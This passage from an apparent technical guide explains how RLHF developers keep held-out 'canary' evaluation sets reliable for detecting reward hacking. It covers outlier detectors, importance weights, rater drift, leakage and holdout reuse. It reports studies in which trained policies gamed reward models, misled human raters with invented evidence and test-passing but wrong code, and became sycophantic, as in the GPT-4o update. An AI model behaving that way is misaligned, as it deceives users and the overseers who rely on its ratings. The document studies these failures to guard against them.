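The overall accuracy figures have a similar problem. The abstract gives a precision of 74% (the share of warnings that are right) and a recall of 79% (the share of real cases found), but these match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in one of the paper's tables. Elsewhere the researchers report 72% and 75% for the combined detectors, which fits the rest of their results better. The detectors worked about as well on Mistral and Qwen models with the same thresholds. That is a useful test of whether they generalize,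 though the same team ran it with the same methods.

### Looking for outliers inside a reward model

Developers can also look at how a reward model represents answers internally, without altering the answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes the method behind the previous section's automatic detector. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards it for keeping information that predicts people's choices and penalises it for keeping anything else. The researchers found that, in this compressed form, hacked answers tended to be far from the starting model's answers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to them.

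They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the starting model's answers vary in each direction:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

$s$ is the list of numbers for a new answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the lists for the starting model's answers. Suppose there are two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer 2 units above the mean on both is one standard deviation away on the first and four on the second, so $D^2 = 1+16 = 17$. If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a squared distance above 9.2, so this answer counts as an outlier.

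The warning sign is a rise in the share of the policy's answers that are outliers at the 1% level. By construction, this share should start at about 1%. In the researchers' own experiments, it stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in the runs with an ordinary reward model, where GPT-4 judged that the answers were getting worse. The pattern held across four language models and 15 sets of prompts.

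GPT-4 also labelled which answers were hacked, using a list of known faults such as excessive caution, missing the point, and repetition. The evidence therefore shows that the outliers match GPT-4's labels, but not that they match human opinion or that the method would find a hack missing from the list.

An answer can also be far from the starting model's without being bad, since a policy that learned something valuable and new might produce outliers. More seriously, a policy can get worse without producing any. In the invented run from earlier sections, a fifth of the starting model's answers already contained padding, so padded answers would look normal. Padding could spread to 90% of answers while the share of outliers stayed near 1%.

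The method also requires developers to train an InfoRM model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably indicate hacking. Developers can use the InfoRM model purely as a monitor, since the researchers also applied it to policies trained on ordinary reward models. They also propose penalising outliers during training, which may improve the policy but would end the detector's independence. Akter and colleagues found a related weakness in their stress test, where a detector's precision fell from 74% to 66% when models learned to evade it.

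### Using cheap warnings to choose what people read

A developer with no extra models can at least compare the policy's reward with the scores in the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues did this separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their policy's helpfulness scores were still in the normal range, but its harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples. This matched the policy's excessive refusals. High scores can also come from real improvement, so the comparison only indicates where the reward is least trustworthy.

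Abahana combined several such signs to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint. The predictor used the current reward, the judges' scores, the reward model's uncertainty, and the length and repetitiveness of the answer. It caught 79% of cases, but five in six of its warnings were wrong. The test used the same prompts and training runs as the predictor's training data, so accuracy on a new run could be lower.

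A false warning rate that high would make the predictor useless for stopping a run, but it can still help developers choose answers for people to read. Suppose the cheap checks flag 200 of 2,000 fresh answers. A random sample of 400 would contain about 40 flagged answers. Developers could instead draw 100 at random from the flagged group and 300 from the rest. If the policy wins 30% of the flagged comparisons and 63% of the others (invented numbers), they weight the results by the size of each group:

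$$0.1\times 30\% + 0.9\times 63\% = 59.7\%$$

The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, about the same as for 400 answers drawn entirely at random, but people read more than twice as many suspicious answers. Without the weights, the win rate would appear to be 55%, and the choice of sample could set off a false alarm.

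## How a frozen set goes out of date

The policy, its users and the raters change while the files in a canary set stay the same. Each decision that developers base on the set also makes it a little less independent. The set can therefore pass every hash check and no longer measure what it did at the start.

### The policy leaves the stored answers behind

The stored answers in a frozen set usually go out of date first. People rated them when the policy still wrote like the starting model, and a few hundred training steps may be enough to change how it writes. Fresh answers avoid this problem but need new ratings. An alternative is to reuse the old ratings and weight each stored answer by $w = \pi/\rho$, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. The limits of this method are easy to calculate.

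*Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which deals with training on slightly outdated answers, measures how much information such weights leave with a standard quantity called the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal, and it falls towards 1 as one answer's weight comes to dominate the rest. In the earlier invented example, 100 padded answers had become 4.5 times as likely and 400 direct answers one-eighth as likely. The effective sample size is therefore $500^2/2{,}031$, so the 500 old ratings were about as informative as 123 new ones.

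In a large set the average weight is close to 1, because averaging $\pi/\rho$ over the starting model's own answers simply adds up the policy's probabilities. The effective share of the set therefore approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} \to \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]} = e^{-D_2}, \qquad D_2 = \log \mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]$$

*Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (2026) gives this limit for simulations in physics. $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a relative of the KL divergence in which large weights have more influence. It can't be smaller than the KL divergence:

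$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = \log \mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2] = D_2$$

The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The next step holds because averaging $w$ over the policy's answers is the same as averaging $w^2$ over the starting model's. The effective share is therefore at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound for language models. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the general rule that Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises.

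If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, $D_2$ is exactly twice the KL divergence and the loss is much faster. Both cases are calculations:

| KL from the starting model | Largest possible effective share | 10,000 stored answers are worth at most | Worth if log weights are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 36.8% | 3,679 | 1,353 |
| 2 nats | 13.5% | 1,353 | 183 |
| 5 nats | 0.67% | 67 | 0.5 |
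| 10 nats | 0.0045% | 0.5 | 0.00002 |

At a distance of 10 nats, 10,000 stored answers are worth less than one new rating. One of Stiennon and colleagues' recommended policies is at 14 nats, where matching a single new rating would take at least 1.2 million stored answers.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) derive a similar limit in a different way in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They show that, in a fairly general setting, a sample of about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation. For a set of 500 stored answers, this gives an outer limit of about 6 nats, but the estimates lose useful precision sooner. If developers want the old ratings to give as much precision as at least 100 new ones, they have to stop at 1.6 nats.

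Stored pairs go out of date twice as fast when both answers come from the starting model as when one is a fixed reference. Van Erven and Harremoës show that divergences add up over independent draws, so a policy 2 nats from the starting model is 4 nats away for a pair, and at most 1.8% of the pairs' value remains. With a fixed reference, the divergence is counted only once.

Weights become extreme quickly because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model writes one at a time. If each token of a 200-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. Small changes have had this effect in training. *TeamTR* (2026) trained a team of three language model agents on mathematics problems, updating one agent at a time. The effective share of the answers collected beforehand was 42% after one update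 and 18% after two, when one answer had a weight of 312. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weighted single tokens instead of whole answers. On a very small model, the effective share fell below half when tokens had lost an average of 0.15 nats of log probability. The formula for normal log weights gives 74% there, so the last column of the table may be too optimistic.

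Developers can calculate the effective sample size at every checkpoint without new ratings, so it is a convenient way to check whether the stored answers are out of date. However, if the set contains none of the answers that the policy is now most likely to give, the weights may all be tiny but similar, and the effective sample size will be high even though the set is out of date. Developers can detect this from the average weight, which should be near 1 but will be far below it.

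### Flatter weights and newer answers

A common way to reduce extreme weights is to raise each one to a power between 0 and 1. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) picks the largest power that keeps the effective sample size above a target. This stabilises training, but on a canary set the resulting estimate describes a policy between the starting model and the current one. If log weights are normal and the target is half the sample, the estimate describes a policy 0.35 nats from the starting model, however much further the current policy has moved.

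The same mismatch affects the reward model's own training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the reward model that best fits preferences between the starting model's answers is generally not the best one for the current policy's answers, even with unlimited data from the starting model. It proposes retraining the reward model on the old pairs, weighted towards the current policy. In a test with a gold reward model in place of people, three rounds of retraining raised a small summarisation policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

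The weights probably contributed little to that result, although it looks like evidence that weighting can keep old ratings useful. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the researchers limited it by raising every weight to the power 0.001. An answer that had become 22,000 times as likely then counted only about 1% more than before. They had also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model. In a separate test with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without reweighting.

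Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use another method that needs no new labels to keep the reward model up to date. They give it access to the policy's internal states and retrain a small part of it at every step, using pairs made up of the answers it scored highest and lowest. If it overrates padding, it will therefore train on pairs that treat the padded answer as the better one. They report better results on standard benchmarks, but a reward model trained on its own scores needs an independent human check more than a frozen reward model does.

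Human ratings of newer answers are the dependable remedy. Bai and colleagues' reward model had 74% agreement on early answers but 67% on answers from trained policies, and a set made only of early answers would have missed that drop. Developers who already pay for ratings of fresh answers at each check can add those answers to the stored part of the set and use them to test the next reward model.

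Newly stored answers can also help with nearby checkpoints, because divergence is then measured from the checkpoint that generated them. The later checkpoint must be within 1.4 nats for 400 of these ratings to be worth 100 new ones. Stored answers can therefore fill the gaps between closely spaced checks, but they can't replace the checks. Ma and colleagues use a simpler method when they reuse old answers for training: they halve an answer's priority after a fixed number of steps. Reuse without this discount made their policies worse. They chose the discount rate by trial because it is hard to predict how fast a policy will move, so a canary set should use the measured divergence instead of a fixed expiry date.

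### Prompts and uses change

The prompts last longer than the stored answers, but they also go out of date. A set drawn from last year's training prompts may contain few requests to operate software or to work through a long document. The correct answers to some questions also change. If a reference answer names the newest version of a programming language, raters will mark it down a year later, and the policy's win rate will rise even if the policy has not improved.

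To find out whether the prompts are still representative, developers can sort a recent random sample of requests into the categories they used to build the set, and compare the shares. When every category is still present, new weights are enough. Suppose that 70% of a set's 400 prompts ask for help with writing and 30% with programming, and that the policy wins 60% and 45% of these comparisons, respectively (invented numbers). Its overall win rate is 55.5%. If programming grows to 60% of use, the same ratings give

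$$0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 45\% = 51\%$$

The effective sample size falls from 400 to 280, a much smaller loss than with reweighted answers, because no category's weight is more than 2. But weighting can't represent a category that the set lacks, so developers have to add prompts for it and have people rate the answers.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend drawing a fixed set from several periods when the material changes over time. A canary set should therefore include prompts from several months of use instead of one week, so that a short-lived trend doesn't dominate. Developers should also write the intended date into any prompt whose correct answer depends on it, and remove the prompt if they can't.

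A change in the developer's policy can make ratings that were once correct wrong. If a company decides that its chatbot should answer medical questions more fully, old ratings that favour short, cautious answers no longer reflect what it wants. The prompts may still be suitable, but people need to rate the answers again under the new instructions.

### New raters and new instructions

New instructions or a new group of raters can move the win rate as much as a real change in the policy, so developers can't simply plot old and new ratings on one graph. The audit-set protocol that Camuffo and colleagues published in January 2026 addresses a similar problem with language models that label text. Researchers freeze about 100 items and run them again whenever the labelling model, its version or its settings change. Checking agreement with human labels is optional but useful. Researchers continue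 if kappa changes by less than 0.05, investigate if it changes by 0.05 to 0.10, and stop if it changes by more.

The protocol includes a template log in which kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.52 after a switch to another model. A similar series of kappas appears in a worked example, but neither series is evidence of how much real labellers drift.

The thresholds are also too tight for human raters. Camuffo and colleagues recommend at least 30 to 50 items for simple labels. With yes-or-no verdicts split evenly, a change of 0.05 in kappa on 50 items is a net change of one or two verdicts. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people are less consistent than that. If raters changed a quarter of their verdicts in no particular direction, kappa on 50 items would typically move by about 0.14. That would count as a failure even though their standards had not changed. It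 takes about 400 items to reduce this noise to 0.05.

Researchers can go back to an old labelling model when a new one fails the check, but developers can't bring back raters who have left. They can instead ask the new raters to judge a random share of the old items without seeing the old verdicts. In an invented example, the old raters gave the policy a win rate of 62% at the last check, and new raters give the next checkpoint 56%. The new raters also judge 200 of the answers from the last check and prefer 55% of them, compared with 62% of the same 200 for the old raters. The apparent fall of 6 points is therefore probably due to stricter raters.

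Subtracting 7 points from all the old results works only if the new raters are stricter by the same amount on every kind of answer. Suppose new instructions tell raters to penalise needless length, and the share of padded answers that they prefer to the reference falls from 46% to 20%, while their verdicts on direct answers stay the same. The win rate of the starting model in the invented run, which padded a fifth of its answers, falls by about 5 points. The win rate of the policy at step 2,000, which padded nine in ten, falls by about 23. A correction measured on the starting model's answers would account for only about 5 of those 23 points, and the rest would look like a decline in the policy.

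So the re-rated items should include answers from several checkpoints, especially the latest and the best so far. Developers should then start a new series under the new standard, with those checkpoints as its first points, and keep the old verdicts in the archive under their old version number.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for models that label text. It identifies recurring errors on a development set, revises the relevant instructions one by one, and tests each version on separate data with the model and its settings fixed. Developers can do the same with people by having the existing raters use the new instructions before any new raters join. The canary set should be used only for the final test, because rewriting the instructions until the canary ratings look right fits the instructions to the set.

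### Leakage and repeated choice

A set can also lose its value when information from it gets into training. A data pipeline may collect every human comparison the company owns, including those from the canary checks. Less obviously, an engineer who reads the policy's failures may write training prompts that closely resemble the canary prompts it failed on. Either way, the policy improves more on the canary prompts than on others.

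A higher win rate on the canary prompts than on new prompts drawn by the same rule suggests that the model has trained on the canary prompts. Reliably detecting a gap of 5 points takes roughly 1,500 prompts of each kind. Searching the training data for canary prompts, as when building the set, takes far less work. If the search shows that a model has already trained on some of them, developers should retire those prompts, or the whole set if they can't tell which ones leaked.

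Repeatedly choosing checkpoints by their scores on the same set makes the set less useful, even when nothing leaks. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true win rate of 60%, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winner's measured win rate will average about 64.7%. The average overestimate is 2.9 points for the best of 5 checkpoints and 6.3 points for the best of 100.

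Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this excess somewhat, because prompts that happen to be easy raise every checkpoint's score and don't affect the choice. If half the variance is common to all 20 checkpoints, the excess is 3.3 points. New ratings of new answers from the chosen checkpoint remove the luck that came from particular answers and raters, but only new prompts can remove the advantage of a checkpoint that happens to suit the current ones.

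When developers list all the candidates in advance, they can correct for the number of comparisons. Correcting is harder when each result influences what they try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this adaptive reuse, and their examples include checking a stopping condition, as developers do with a canary set. They illustrate the danger with a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, in which an analyst selects the variables that seem related to an outcome and then tests them on the same data. The relationships appear statistically significant even when every variable is noise.

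One solution is the reusable holdout. Analysts work freely with one set of data but can reach a second set only through a program called Thresholdout. They submit a measurement that gives each item a value between 0 and 1, and the program compares the measurement's averages on the two sets. If the averages are close, the analyst learns only that the result holds. If they differ, the result has overfitted the working data, and the program returns the second set's average with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added. Because analysts learn so little about the second set, they can't easily fit their choices to it.

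If the holdout items are random and independent, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this cap on overfitted results as a limitation and proposes a method that returns only yes or no.

A second method from Dwork and colleagues also limits how much the training team learns from the set. Suppose the people running the checks tell the team only whether an alarm has sounded, and it sounds at most twice in 20 checks. Then only 211 different records are possible, compared with over a million if any pattern of alarms could occur. The chance that the set misleads the team grows at most in proportion to the number of possible records. If the team instead sees exact win rates from 400 ratings, each check alone has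 401 possible results. This is a good reason to keep detailed results from the people who choose the training settings, at least until the run ends.

The full reusable holdout is less attractive for a canary set. In ordinary machine learning, testing another model on the holdout costs almost nothing, so the number of questions the method permits matters a great deal. With a canary set, every question about a new checkpoint needs new human ratings on both sets, and the budget will run out long before the permitted questions do. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the holdout, so it offers no protection when people start using the model differently.

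A sealed second set is simpler. Developers draw it by the same rule as the working set, store it where the training team can't read it, and open it only for a major decision such as a release. In the example with 20 equal checkpoints, the winner's expected win rate on the sealed set would be 60%, its true rate. This would need 400 ratings on top of the 8,000 used for the working set. Developers must not use the sealed set both to choose among finalists and to produce the published result, since that would bring back the same bias on a smaller scale. Once they have acted on the result, they should treat the set as used and seal a new one.

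### Refreshing part of the set at a time

Since the parts of a canary set age at different speeds, they need different rules. The proportions here are suggestions, because no study seems to have compared refresh schedules for this purpose:

| Part | When to refresh it | What to replace or add | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Between training runs | A random quarter | The other three-quarters |
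| Targeted prompts | When somebody finds a new hack | New prompts and their controls | The old ones, since old faults can return |
| Stored answers | After each human check | Some of the newly rated answers | The references and the starting model's answers |
| Ratings | When raters or instructions change | New verdicts on a random share | The original verdicts, in the archive |
| Sealed set | After a decision based on it | All of it | Nothing sealed; the opened prompts can join the working set |

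Developers should choose which prompts to retire at random. If they remove the ones on which the policy does badly, the win rate rises even though the policy hasn't improved. They should also keep the prompts fixed during a run, so that every checkpoint is tested on the same ones.

Camuffo and colleagues go further, saying that researchers should never modify an audit set and that anyone who revises one should discard all comparisons with the old version. This is the right rule for anyone tempted to plot two versions as one line. But it wastes information when most prompts are the same in both versions, because the shared prompts can be used to link them.

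To link the old and new versions of the set, people rate the same checkpoint on both. Suppose 300 of 400 prompts stay, and the policy wins 60% of comparisons on those, 64% on the 100 retiring prompts and 56% on the 100 new ones. Its win rate is then 61% on the old version and 59% on the new. The policy is the same, so the 2-point drop comes from the change of prompts. Measuring it takes 500 ratings instead of 400. The higher win rate on the retiring prompts might also be a sign of leakage, although with only 100 prompts in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

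The link at each refresh has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and these errors accumulate. After four refreshes, when none of the original prompts may remain, the total is about 3.5 points, the same as for two unrelated sets of 400 prompts. To compare across several versions, it is better to run the old checkpoint on the current prompts and pay for new ratings.

Frequent refreshing makes a frozen set much less useful. Replacing every prompt between two checks makes paired comparison impossible, and pairing halved the number of prompts needed in the earlier example. Each refresh also gives developers another chance to pick prompts that suit the policy. If they reset the baseline with every version, a policy that gets one point worse each time could lose six points over six versions without setting off an alarm. The original baseline should stay in the records, and nobody should refresh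 the set while an alarm is unresolved.

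## When the human ratings are themselves wrong

The checks described so far all assume the human ratings are correct. They therefore miss any error the raters share with the reward model, because the reward and the human win rate then rise together and no gap appears.

### More approval without more correct answers

Measuring this kind of error requires tasks where the truth is known independently of the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied reward model accuracy) used two. In the first, a policy read a story, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test for which three to five people had settled the correct answers without a time limit. In the second, a policy wrote Python programs for problems from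 APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers used PPO to train policies of about 7 billion parameters. For each task, people then judged the policy's answers to 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could refer to the story. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

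| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

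Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

The programming reward shows how a bad reward can look good on a canary set. Wen and colleagues based it on a pilot study in which raters typically tried two or three simple tests per program. The reward's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, while the raters' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63. A developer who checked the reward against human ratings would have found that it agreed with them nearly as well as another rater did.

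The trained policies had learned to get past the raters' usual checks. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed a rater's first test. Trained programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing and less on reading. In the reading task, the arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the policy had made up.

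Raters can also miss a real improvement. When Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness, the answers got better, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the policies had learned to choose the right answer but not to argue for it, and their weak explanations left raters unsure. A canary set would have shown little progress or raised a false alarm.

### A dispute about the training

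It is less clear how often ordinary training produces policies like these. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reading policy had trained on stories cut off after a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models had not seen the stories at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right. By their account, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after it, both close to guessing.

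Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. This suggests that the missing text accounts for most of the lost improvement, though the model and the prompt also mattered.

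The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The replicators write in their longer discussion, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

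On the same page, the original researchers reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it. The first point is reasonable, but the second is harder to accept for this experiment because the raters had the story, even if three minutes was too short to read it properly.

The critique disputes the explanation of how the policies became so misleading, but not the raters' verdicts. So the study is good evidence that experienced raters can approve of a policy more without its answers improving, but weak evidence of how often this happens in well-run training. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say the problem has already occurred in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

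### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the model became sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

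Before the release, the offline evaluations, which run a new model on stored test sets, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, a small group of users also seemed to like the model, based on their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model at OpenAI said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no release test for it.

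OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust favourable numbers or a few people's unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". The problem was clear within two days of the full release. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

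Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an early trial for volunteers. According to the first account, OpenAI was also revising how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. These are the company's own descriptions of its plans, and neither account covers how well the changes worked.

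### Would a canary set have caught it?

A canary set would probably miss sycophancy if its raters chose the answer they preferred. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, in both imagined and live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. Raters who read someone else's conversation may be less swayed by flattery than the person being flattered, but a developer can't count on that.

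Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as one objective and two sycophantic assistants, and kept an unmodified baseline. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the objective assistant was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the more sycophantic assistant 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one of the assistants to discuss political questions or improve an email. They found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the baseline and the sycophantic ones about the same. If a policy drifted from the baseline's behaviour to that of the more sycophantic assistant, its satisfaction ratings might not change even as its accuracy under repeated challenge fell sharply.

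The wording of the question may affect how people rate responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice the most objective. A rater asked only for an overall preference could be reporting any of these judgments.

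So a canary set could have caught the GPT-4o problem if it included both prompts that invite flattery and instructions for raters to mark flattery down. As a made-up example, suppose such prompts make up 5% of ordinary use, and properly instructed raters prefer the policy's answers to them 60% of the time before an update and 30% afterwards. In a random sample of 400 prompts, the overall win rate falls by only 1.5 points. In a separate set of 50 targeted prompts, it falls by 30 points, or about three standard errors.

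With those instructions, the gap between the reward and the human ratings would again indicate reward hacking. A reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would keep scoring flattering answers highly, while the raters rejected them. But the developers would first have to think of flattery as a fault. They would also need some multi-turn prompts, because OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had not fully considered how users' interactions develop over time. In the second, it wrote that stored memories of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse, so a few prompts should include those too.

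Written comments from raters and expert testers may be the best protection against faults that nobody has anticipated. In this case, a few vague comments were more informative than the favourable averages. Before a run, developers could set a number of similar complaints that would trigger a closer reading of the answers, whatever the win rate.

### More time and better tools

The most obvious remedy is to give raters more time. The QuALITY answers came from people without a time limit, so the stories contained the information needed to judge the arguments. Wen and colleagues' readers would probably have made fewer mistakes with an hour instead of three minutes, but the researchers did not test this.

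Slow ratings take a lot of expert time, so developers can use them to check a sample of the quick ones. In a made-up example, quick raters and experts judge the same 200 answers. The quick raters approve 40 answers that the experts reject, and the experts approve 20 that the quick raters reject, so the quick approval rate is 10 points higher. If both groups were equally generous, the 60 disagreements should split about evenly. A 40–20 split is 2.6 standard errors from an even split, which is good evidence that the quick raters are too generous. At an hour per answer, the comparison takes 200 hours of expert time. Developers could do it once early in the run and again before a release to see whether the difference has grown.

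Tools help raters only if the policy hasn't learned to produce wrong outputs that pass their checks. The programming students could run any test they liked, yet they misjudged 45.7% of programs after the policy was trained, because its programs passed the simple tests that people tend to write. Incorrect programs would be less likely to pass a larger set of tests written in advance and kept out of training. Wen and colleagues list ways for language models to assist raters, such as writing critiques, generating test cases or debating each other, but note that few studies had tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

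Selecting raters carefully didn't solve the problem either. The researchers started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and removed those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model during practice. The results in the table come from those who remained.

### Questions with known answers

When a question has a correct answer, developers can give it to the raters. A rater who knows that the answer is B will not accept an argument for A, however well written. But raters may then check only the final answer and stop reading the explanation. It also doesn't work for requests such as a letter of complaint, which has no single correct answer.

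Another option is to mix questions with known answers into the set without telling the raters which ones they are. Developers can then measure how often raters approve of correct and incorrect answers. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of incorrect answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

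$$v = as + (1-a)f$$

and solving for the true accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{v-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose that at the first check of a training run, raters approve 60% of the policy's answers, including 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. The policy's accuracy is then $(60-40)/(80-40)$, or 50%. At a later check, approval has risen to 70%. If raters still approved correct and incorrect answers at the same rates, accuracy would now be 75%. But if the policy has learned to argue better and raters now approve 60% of its incorrect answers, accuracy is $(70-60)/(80-60)$, still 50%, and the whole rise in approval came from persuasion.

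Stored answers can't reveal this, because a wrong answer from the starting model is as easy to spot at the later check as it was at the first. The estimate of $f$ would stay at 40%. Developers have to measure $f$ on fresh answers from the current policy to questions with known solutions. Stored wrong answers are still useful for checking that the raters are paying attention.

A program may be able to measure accuracy without raters on the questions with known solutions. The correction is for the other questions, and it assumes that the policy misleads people equally often on both kinds. It is also noisy. With 400 ratings, an approval rate of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and dividing by the 20-point difference between $s$ and $f$ increases this to more than 11 points, even if $s$ and $f$ are known exactly. As $f$ approaches $s$, approval becomes uninformative about correctness.

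### Rating an answer after its consequences are known

People can rate advice highly before acting on it and then find that it was bad. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given as soon as each conversation ended, and another on ratings given after the judge had learned the outcome of the customer's decision, such as whether the chosen television had the required resolution. The judge in training was a language model, but 200 people tested the finished assistants. They rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

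| Measured in the human test | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails their requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product is suitable, true utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The two assistants' immediate ratings are too close to distinguish, so a canary set that used only those ratings would have shown them as equally good, although one often led people to buy the wrong thing.

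Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what evaluators expect to happen, and the assistant's answer can distort that expectation. An outcome avoids this problem if it comes from facts the answer can't influence. They prove that showing evaluators the outcome generally reduces the problem. Their simulated outcomes came from a language model that had not seen the conversation.

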